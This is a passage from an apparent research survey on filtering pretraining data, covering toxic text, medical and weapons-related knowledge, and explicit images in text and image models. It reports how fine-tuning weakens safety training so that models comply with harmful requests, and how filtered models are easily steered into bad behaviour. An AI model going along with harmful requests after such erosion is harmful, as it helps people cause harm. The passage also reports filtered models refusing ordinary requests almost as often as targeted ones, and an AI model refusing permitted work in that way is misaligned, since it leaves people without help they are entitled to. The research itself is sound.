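In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often a model complies with harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a corpus that included FineWeb-Edu and scored its web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). All the models then received the same kind of post-training, which included safety examples, and afterward refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only after the team fine-tuned them again on school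 mathematics problems, which weakened the safety training.

The model trained on the original data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised this to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. That is plausible, but a five-point difference between two small models is weak evidence for it.

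Next, they had another language model rewrite the pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the risks or give context. Adding these pages to the safe ones brought compliance down to 33.6%. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a gentle conversation between a parent and child about racism. The rewriting keeps the subject but replaces the original register with an educational one, so a model trained on a corpus treated this way could learn a lot about prejudice but very little about how prejudiced people talk.

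The team turned the worst pages, those scored 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. This cut compliance to 25.1%. Adding moral lessons based on the same material cut it to 20.0%. The refusals cover "sexual or adult content" alongside fraud, hacking and physical harm, so a model could learn to refuse erotica before post-training.

Finally, the team inserted a warning label at a random 5% of positions in harmful pages. As the model wrote, the software compared several possible continuations and dropped the half that the label was most likely to follow. With the labels and this selection method, compliance fell to about 8%. Adding the labels only during fine-tuning left it at about 30%.

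These steps build on one another, so the size of each drop depends partly on the order the team added them in. They also add new synthetic text, which could help for reasons unrelated to safety. The paper is inconsistent about side effects, since its introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no increase.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) extended this work by starting the rewriting, refusals and labels at different points in training. The base model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe under ordinary sampling. Most of the researchers also worked on the earlier paper, and they used the same datasets, so this isn't an independent replication. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of general trivia questions correctly,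 compared with 12.7% for a model trained on the rewritten material from the start. Some of that gap may come from extra facts in the synthetic text.

### Where the two sides disagree

Some argue that a model must be trained on toxic text to recognize and avoid it, while others argue that removing such text reduces harm with acceptable drawbacks. Developers can act on both views. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering explicit material from the corpus, then training a separate safety model and transferring its behavior to the final model.

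The experiments agree that base models that learn to predict more toxic text write more of it by default, and this includes Li and colleagues' own 4chan models. The evidence also suggests that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognize it, but the benefit is small unless the alternative is very heavy filtering. A developer can also use a separate moderation model to recognize toxic text.

Studies disagree more about how removing toxic text affects general ability. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic from the training data of very small models, which reduced their bias but slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much, so the decline came from having less text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* suggests that losing toxic pages is worse than losing other pages. Both could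 be right, since deleting a whole page also deletes the useful sentences around an insult.

The main dispute is about models after post-training, and here the two sides often measure different outcomes. Li and colleagues count hateful or rude wording, while Maini and colleagues count compliance with dangerous requests, even when the response is polite. A courteous guide to making a weapon would count as harmful only on the second measure. The results therefore don't directly contradict one another, but they don't settle the matter for a large commercial chatbot either. The best evidence for keeping some toxic text is that preference tuning worked better on the model that had seen 4chan, though this result comes from models with only a billion parameters.

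The argument for exposure may also apply less to technical subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in a hostile context, whereas a model trained without medical text can easily identify a medical question as unfamiliar.

None of these measures shows how well a model writes crude or hostile language. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025), altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen rewrote neutral sentences as toxic ones, but they relied on a small, repetitive set of insults. The finding doesn't show whether filtering or post-training was responsible. Toxicity scores can also fall because a model writes less. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a detoxified version of GPT-2 used fewer toxic words per thousand tokens, but its replies to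 toxic prompts were shorter, and some were empty.

### The missing experiment on erotic writing

None of these experiments isolates consensual erotic text from hate and abuse. A filter based on Perspective can remove a love scene along with a racist rant. The 4chan posts came from a political board. Maini and colleagues put adult content on the same scale as fraud and violence, and started with FineWeb-Edu, whose filter had already removed almost all adult pages. Even the unfiltered Pile is an imperfect baseline, because its creators left out some sources they considered too toxic or explicit.

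Using these results to predict the effect of removing only erotica would therefore be a mistake. The 4chan result doesn't show that erotic fiction would make a chatbot easier to control, and the results on toxic output don't show that removing it would make a chatbot less abusive. A direct test would be to train two models on the same general text, adding erotica to one and an equal amount of other fiction to the other, and then give both the same post-training. Readers could compare how well the models write a love scene or understand an innuendo, and automatic tests could compare how much hate speech they produce.

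## Experiments that remove a whole subject

The closest evidence on the effects of removing erotica comes from experiments that removed other subjects. The researchers filtered training data to stop models from learning dangerous skills, and they did so more thoroughly than most developers filter sexual text. Their results show how large a coverage gap filtering can create.

### Removing medicine word by word

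In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show dangerous skills. They trained the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu.

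Rathi and Radford first identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. A word list would have worked badly because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. One model described each feature, and another selected about 600 as medical. The researchers labeled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

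Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label the rest.

They then compared three ways of filtering. The first deleted whole documents that a classifier judged medical. The second let the model read medical tokens but did not penalize it for failing to predict them, much as Wang and colleagues did with toxic Reddit posts. The third replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw the original.

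The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of their tokens were medical, so deleting those documents wasted the rest. The classifier also missed a lot of medical text, because 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A news story about farming, for instance, might mention a disease once. Rathi and Radford compared models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, and found that those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers than those trained with document filtering.

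### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The paper's headline result is that removing medical tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. To calculate this, the researchers measured how well the filtered model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well:

slowdown = computing used by the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical score

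A slowdown of 7,000 means that if the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would be just as good at medical text after one hour on the same computer.

A 7,000-fold difference in computing can correspond to only a modest drop in the filtered model's performance, because models improve slowly as computing grows. If every tenfold increase in computing cut the prediction penalty by 10%, 7,000 times as much computing would cut it by only about a third.

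The slowdown can be converted into model size because Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means that their filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. Deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters. Since 22 million is well below the smallest size in their main series, the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line and is best treated as a rough estimate.

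The slowdown grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same widening gap on several technical subjects in models with up to 5 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports it in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, but greater size didn't close the gap at the sizes tested here. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might still learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

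The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In written answers, a model trained without a penalty on medical tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the usual causes of botulism in adults. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that both involve temperatures below 0°C.

These answers are wrong, but several of them still sound like a chatbot giving health advice, with numbered tips and a reassuring tone. The models had learned that style from other text, including the chat examples used in fine-tuning. A model can therefore write fluently in the default style for a subject it knows almost nothing about.

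### Two experiments on weapons-related text

Anthropic tried document filtering on a more sensitive subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on the filtered data and the other on the original.

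The main result was a 33% relative fall on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge. Accuracy dropped from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 points, but a model that guessed at random would score 25%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored low on this material, so the experiment can't show how much a stronger model would lose. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, which makes the true relative fall uncertain by several percentage points. At the filtering threshold the team selected, scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

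In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their first filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. If a document contained at least two of these terms, they either removed it immediately or, in the two-stage version, passed it to a classifier that judged the whole document. Even with the classifier at every stage of training, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

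For both filtered models below, the blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. The models differ in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific papers and example questions. The two biology tests measure harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Filter in the final stage | Final-stage documents removed | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
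|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at any stage | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the prompt left out the four answer options, the software measured the probability the model assigned to each one separately and took the highest as its answer. Filtering lowered scores on that version to about chance. When the prompt listed all four options, the models kept half or slightly more of their lead over chance after filtering. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could answer almost a third of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those easy questions, but subtler clues may remain.

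Filtering had little effect on general ability. Nearly all of the two-stage model's apparent improvement comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. The paper reports the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another, so much of the improvement could be noise.

### Damage to nearby subjects

In all three language experiments, models still performed well on subjects distant from the one removed, but their performance on neighboring subjects was more at risk. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

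Benchmarks can miss other losses. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few of the documents that even their two-stage filter had removed, including an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. A filter aimed at dangerous biology had removed some ordinary writing about life during the pandemic. None of the general tests in the paper would show whether the model had become worse at discussing that period. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists unintended effects on other subjects as an open question.

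Labeling errors can also let unwanted text through the filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

Developers also can't easily tell in advance which classifier will work. In a test on artificial documents, Anthropic's most accurate classifier was a large model following written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. The same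 could easily happen with a classifier for sexual content that developers tested on obvious pornography and then used on novels and advice columns.

### What a model can learn from everything else

Removing a subject from the training data leaves related text, which may teach part of that subject. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this with chess. They trained models to predict the moves in recorded games, but for some models they switched off the penalty for wrong predictions whenever a player was in check. The rules require a player in check to respond to the threat immediately.

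A model trained this way did not learn that it must respond to check. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But it was nearly as good at choosing between legal responses. The legal response it rated most likely matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% for random choice. Models trained only on games without any checks did about as well, so the models learned to choose good responses from ordinary play, not from reading the missing moves.

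For this skill, a simple formula predicted how much a partial filter would cost. Let f be the share of examples that the model still learns from, and compare models that are equally good at predicting everything else. Then

odds with share f = f × (odds with all examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

where the odds are the probability of a legal response divided by the probability of an illegal one. Suppose a model trained on every example responds legally 90% of the time, which is odds of 9, and a model trained on none manages 50%, which is odds of 1. Keeping a tenth of the examples gives odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or about 64%. The surviving tenth is worth something, but most of the remaining ability comes from other text. The formula also worked fairly well for the capitals of countries in a model with 7 billion parameters. For several other skills it was inaccurate until the researchers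 adjusted it to the data.

The missing skill was also quick to learn later. Once Marosi and Antal restored the penalty, the best chess models needed less than 1% of the text a new model would need to reach the same level, not counting a short warm-up. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn a scrambled version of the rule with arbitrary correct answers. This suggests that the head start came from knowing chess and not just from being well trained.

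The head start was narrow, though. Training one model to answer knight checks, which a player can't block, made it slightly worse at positions where blocking was the only way out of check.

### Removing knowledge and removing a tendency

Filtering has the advantage of being harder to reverse than attempts to erase a subject after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both found that filtered models needed considerably more further training to regain the subject than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. Filtered models can still learn the subject later, as the chess results show, and Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed material restored most of what their protein models had lost.

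Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a relevant passage helps models answer questions about rare facts.

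These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, in which filtered models still produced abuse and sometimes became harder to make safe. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model can pick up a tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, from almost anywhere in the corpus, because the tendency requires no precise knowledge. If this hypothesis is right, filtering should remove facts more durably than tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

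The team tested the second half of the idea on two of the models from Maini and colleagues. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to further training towards harmful compliance, and it was much easier to steer into bad behavior with examples in the prompt. This fits the hypothesis, but the test is weak because the biology models were four times as large and had different data, filters and post-training, any of which could explain why filtering worked better on them. A stronger test would remove a body of facts and a tendency from the same corpus, then measure how quickly the same kind of model regains each.

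Rathi and Radford's results on refusal give the hypothesis some further support. A model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. It only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. This result runs against Li and colleagues' argument that a model needs some experience of bad material to learn to avoid it. However, a model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

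However, unfamiliarity is a crude signal. Small models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects, but were worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. If filtering out sexual content had the same effect, a model might learn to refuse the whole subject but struggle to tell a question about contraception from a request for pornography.

### Slang, fiction and sexual knowledge

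None of these experiments removed slang, adult fiction or sexual knowledge, so anything they suggest about those is an analogy.

For slang, both the split between facts and tendencies and the theory of rare facts suggest that filtering should hurt a model's knowledge of a subculture's vocabulary more than its ability to write in a casual tone. The chess results also suggest that knowing general English would help a model less in learning a missing slang word later, because the word's meaning is mostly arbitrary, like the scrambled rule.

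The most relevant result for fiction comes from a small test by Roland and colleagues, who used two million artificial children's stories on 48 topics and left some topics out of training. On stories about a deadline, a model that had never trained on that topic did as well as the full model did after 65% of its training. That is a slowdown by a factor of about 1.5, compared with thousands for medicine, though the two measures differ slightly. The gap could be much larger for adult fiction, because simple stories written to a pattern have a lot in common. A model trained on plenty of romance and drama would still probably learn much of what a love scene needs, such as character, tension and pacing, but it could lack the explicit vocabulary and conventions of erotica, much as the chess model lacked one rule.

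Sexual knowledge includes many facts about anatomy, health and practice, so in principle a thorough filter could leave a model as ignorant of sex as Rathi and Radford's models were of medicine. But Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from every kind of document, and a comparable filter for sex would have to cover novels, advice columns, song lyrics and health pages as well as pornography sites. Most filters that developers have described are much less thorough, and Mendu and colleagues found both explicit pages and neutral discussion of sex in C4 and FineWeb. The roughly 30-fold slowdown from deleting documents is therefore a better guide to their effect than the 7,000-fold one, and even 30 may be too high for a filter that only blocks web addresses.

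Judging by the medical answers, a model with almost no information about sex would probably misuse innuendo and state false basic facts with confidence, as the filtered model did with botulism. If a chatbot writes an accurate but tame love scene, the cause is more likely its default style or a partial refusal than a severe gap in its training data.

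## Explicit-image filtering in image generators

OpenAI and Stability AI each removed sexual images from the training data of well-known image generators and published some of the results. These cases are closer to the missing experiment on erotic writing than the work on toxic text or medicine is, although differences between images and text limit the comparison.

### How an image generator learns

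A text-to-image model trains on millions of captioned pictures. In the most common method, the training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to use the caption to help remove the noise. It can then turn pure noise and a prompt into a new picture. A separate network called a text encoder first converts the caption or prompt into numbers. Developers often take an encoder already trained on other data and freeze it, so it stays the same while the image model learns. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 3. The encoder can therefore carry knowledge from text or pictures that the image model's developers never filtered.

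Changing the text encoder can also remove knowledge from a model. Users of Stable Diffusion 2 found it harder to generate nudity, celebrities and the styles of named artists. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, attributed the loss of nudity to data cleaning and the other changes to the way the new version encoded text.

### OpenAI's filter and the missing women

In a 2022 post about its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI described how it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data. The company trained classifiers on a few hundred examples for each category, then improved them with harder cases that people had labeled. It set the classifiers to remove anything doubtful, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's content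 rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the original. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material on request, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The audits of text filters found a similar problem with identity terms.

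The change in the captions looks small compared with the change in the CEO pictures. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. The filter may have removed an unusual number of pictures of women at work, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so it is hard to tell.

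OpenAI corrected the imbalance its filter caused by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, so cats make up two thirds of what is left. Doubling the training penalty on every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the balance.

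To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI took equal numbers of pictures from the original and filtered collections and trained another classifier to guess which collection each picture came from. It then gave each remaining picture this weight:

weight = P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the original collection and 1/3 of the filtered one. The classifier should therefore give a dog picture a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of coming from the original, which gives it a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat picture a weight of 0.75, so a dog picture counts twice as much as a cat picture.

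OpenAI made this classifier weak so that it would pick up only broad categories, such as dogs or women. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving picture the same weight, which would change nothing.

With the weights, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the original data and the other was 1% more frequent. OpenAI's post swaps the order of the words here, so it isn't clear which was which, but the gap shrank from eight points to two. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. The method is meant only to undo the filter's effect, so the preference for male CEOs remained.

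Reweighting also can't restore the removed images. If a filter removes most photographs of women in swimwear, reweighting means the model trains more often on the remaining photographs of women, but few of those show swimwear.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI said this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women. In early tests, the people DALL·E 3 drew were mostly white, young and female. The new filters may have contributed to that, but OpenAI had also changed other parts of the system.

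### Proportion and number

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues isolated the effect of the data much better in *No Safe Dose* (May 2026). They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on seven collections of captioned pictures generated by FLUX and Midjourney. A classifier called LlavaGuard labeled 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures unsafe, in categories that included nudity, sexual content, violence, hate and weapons.

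Each finished model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to provoke unsafe images. The last column gives LlavaGuard's ratings.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Outputs rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
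| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Two models were trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the one with a training set of one million pictures produced noticeably more unsafe outputs than the one with eight million. When unsafe pictures stayed at 1.2% of the training set, cutting their number from 96,000 to 12,000 made no statistically significant difference. The smallest training set did worse, possibly because it was too small to train a good model.

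Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million viewings in total, so a model with a smaller collection trained on each picture more often. This complicates the comparison, because a higher unsafe share also meant more viewings of unsafe pictures. In a revised version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% unsafe share for twice as long. Its unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share instead added 1.6 points. This supports their conclusion about proportion, though they ran the longer test only once.

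Safe prompts led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on nudity than on unsafe output overall. Removing the unsafe 1.2% of the training data lowered the share of outputs rated as nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%, a fall of about 40%. The ratings for hate and self-harm didn't fall.

### Why unsafe pictures remained

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining 16.6% to the frozen text encoder, which had learned unsafe associations from its own training data. Their main evidence was that the figure dropped to 9.6% when they switched to SafeCLIP, an encoder with extra training to weaken such associations. But SafeCLIP is based on a different encoder, CLIP, which gave 14.7% without the extra training, so the fairer comparison is between 14.7% and 9.6%. A safer encoder could also turn an unsafe prompt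 into a milder one, which would reduce unsafe pictures no matter where the model had learned to draw them.

The revision weakens the original explanation. The team found the direction in the encoder's output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones and removed it. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference within the margin of error. They now suspect that the image model combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. This is plausible, since a model that can draw skin and bodies may not need to train on many nudes to draw one. But they reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out alternatives, and the encoder might still contribute in ways that removing one direction doesn't affect.

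Classifier error could affect the result in two ways. First, LlavaGuard may have left unsafe pictures in the supposedly clean training data. When the team kept only pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, the rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Only 1% of the pictures in the original clean set were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. In the main experiment, an unsafe share of 1.2% raised the rate by four points, so missed pictures could explain a few points of the 16.6% rate but probably not all of it.

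Second, the classifiers may wrongly flag safe outputs. On the same pictures, two of the classifiers gave a rate of 9.2% and a third gave 19.3%, so the exact figure means little. *LlavaGuard* (2024) gives an accuracy of about 94% even on clear-cut cases and blames inconsistent human labels for the rest. If LlavaGuard made mistakes 6% of the time in both directions, and t were the true unsafe share, then

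0.94t + 0.06(1 − t) = 0.166

and t would be about 12%. To explain the whole remainder, it would have to flag one safe picture in six.

The classifier may well make more errors on malformed pictures. A quarter of the way through training, it flagged 29% to 34% of pictures from the model with no unsafe data, depending on the run, but only about 16% by the end. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better at drawing nudity or violence, so the classifier was probably flagging malformed pictures. The team also noticed that too much fine-tuning caused visual errors in one model's pictures, which triggered the classifier.

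The remainder also varied between runs, from 11.4% to 20.1% for the clean model in one set of repeats. The table of these repeats may contain a copying error, because its first row and first column are identical for both models tested. Two later training runs both gave about 15.6%. Some unsafe output almost certainly remained after filtering, but 16.6% is too precise a figure. Human ratings of a few hundred flagged pictures would give a better estimate.

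### Did filtering damage anatomy in Stable Diffusion?

Many users believe that removing nudity made Stable Diffusion worse at drawing people. They argue that artists learn anatomy from nude models, so an image generator may need nudes too.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says the company filtered the training data using a classifier score of 0.1 as the cutoff, which removed any picture rated even slightly likely to be pornographic. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and made it harder to generate people. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 and reported better anatomy and hands.

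Version 2.1 raised the filter's cutoff to 0.98, but the model also received up to 220,000 extra training steps, according to a model card on Hugging Face. The improvement could therefore have come from the extra training, from pictures of clothed people that the first filter had wrongly removed, or from nudity that the looser filter let through. Stability AI emphasizes the wrongly removed pictures, which would mean that the model needed more pictures of people but not necessarily more nudes.

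*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2 could still draw nudity despite the filter. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared versions 1.4 and 2. For sexual prompts, the probability of an inappropriate picture fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. For prompts such as "Japanese body", which don't ask for nudity, it fell from 0.36 to 0.12. This resembles the earlier prediction that a text filter has more effect on suggestive prompts than on blunt ones. The new encoder may explain some of the difference, though, and the researchers warn that one of their classifiers often flags harmless pictures.

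Stability AI also filtered explicit images for Stable Diffusion 3. When it released the Medium version in June 2024, users posted pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Some of them blamed censorship, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). Justin Maier also blamed censorship, but he has an interest in the question because he heads Civitai, a site for sharing image models that allows pornography. The reporter for 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* could not confirm the cause, and Stability AI did not respond to questions.

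According to 404 Media, some users got better results by listing sexual terms as things the picture should not contain. If so, those terms still affected the model, perhaps through its encoders, and a lack of nudes in the training data may not fully explain the problem. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports that Stability AI later admitted the release had fallen short of its standards and advertised the next version with a picture of a woman lying on grass. The next version's better pictures don't show what was wrong with the earlier model.

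Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, but their result doesn't settle whether it makes models worse at drawing bodies. Their scores measured overall realism, how well pictures matched their captions, and predicted human preference, but not anatomical errors such as extra fingers or wrongly bent limbs. They also removed only 1.2% of a synthetic collection, while Stability AI's filter removed a great many pictures of real people. A proper test would train the same model on unfiltered pictures, on strictly filtered pictures, and on a third set without nudes but with the clothed people put back. Human judges could then count the anatomical errors in each model's pictures. Outsiders can't reconstruct the original cases because image-model developers usually don't disclose their training data in detail, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes.

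### What carries over to text

Overcautious filters probably cause the same problem in images and text. An image filter that removes people along with pornography is like a word list that removes sex education along with erotica, and the obvious remedy for both is a narrower filter. Reweighting could help with text too, for example by restoring the share of writing about gay life, but it couldn't restore words that a blocklist had removed completely.

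The finding about proportion probably carries over to what a language model tends to write, but less well to what it has learned. Training on 12,000 unsafe pictures led to about as many unsafe outputs as training on 96,000, but the researchers didn't measure whether those outputs were equally varied or well drawn. The number of examples of each expression should matter much more for slang.

Language models also lack a separately trained encoder that could supply information filtered out of their training data. An image generator trained without nude images still receives information about the word "nude" from its encoder. A language model learns both what a word means and how to use it mostly from the same corpus, so a thorough text filter can remove both.

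The anatomy argument is even harder to apply to text. Clothed people have the same hands and joints as naked ones, so an image generator can learn most of anatomy from ordinary photographs if enough of them survive the filter. A language model can't learn the meaning of an unfamiliar sexual euphemism from ordinary prose in the same way.

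## Tracing lost variety through post-training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a language model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can compare many answers from each checkpoint to find the stage of post-training at which variety falls. Checkpoints of one model share a pretraining corpus, so a word list or quality filter applied to that corpus can't by itself explain a difference between them.

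### Measuring variety

Suppose four people ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee and get these answers:

- My coffee got mugged.
- Someone mugged my espresso.
- A thief mugged the latte.
- Decaf is just bean soup.

Most readers would say there are only two jokes in these answers, but a measure based on wording would rate them as varied because their 18 words include 15 different ones.

To compare meanings, researchers use a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in space. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of answers,

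semantic diversity = 1 − (average cosine over all pairs of answers)

If the three mugging jokes count as identical and the decaf joke as unrelated to them, three of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other three a cosine of 0, so the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines, divided by the number of answers. In this case they are the shares of answers that contain each joke, 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a score of about 1.75. Two jokes that appeared equally often would score 2, and four unrelated jokes would score 4.

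*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) checks how well measures of variety match people's idea of it. Crowdworkers had written five different continuations of a text, then paraphrased one of them five times. A measure based on meaning distinguished the varied sets from the paraphrased ones 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the kind of text. A measure that counted distinct words and phrases did so about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

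### Three ways to train Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and the same base model. They tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarizing news, solving mathematics problems, programming, answering everyday requests and writing stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from every model and removed any written reasoning, so the measures covered only the final answers.

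Besides the base model, three of the 13 belong to a reasoning line called Think. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of a model working through a problem before answering, all generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning.

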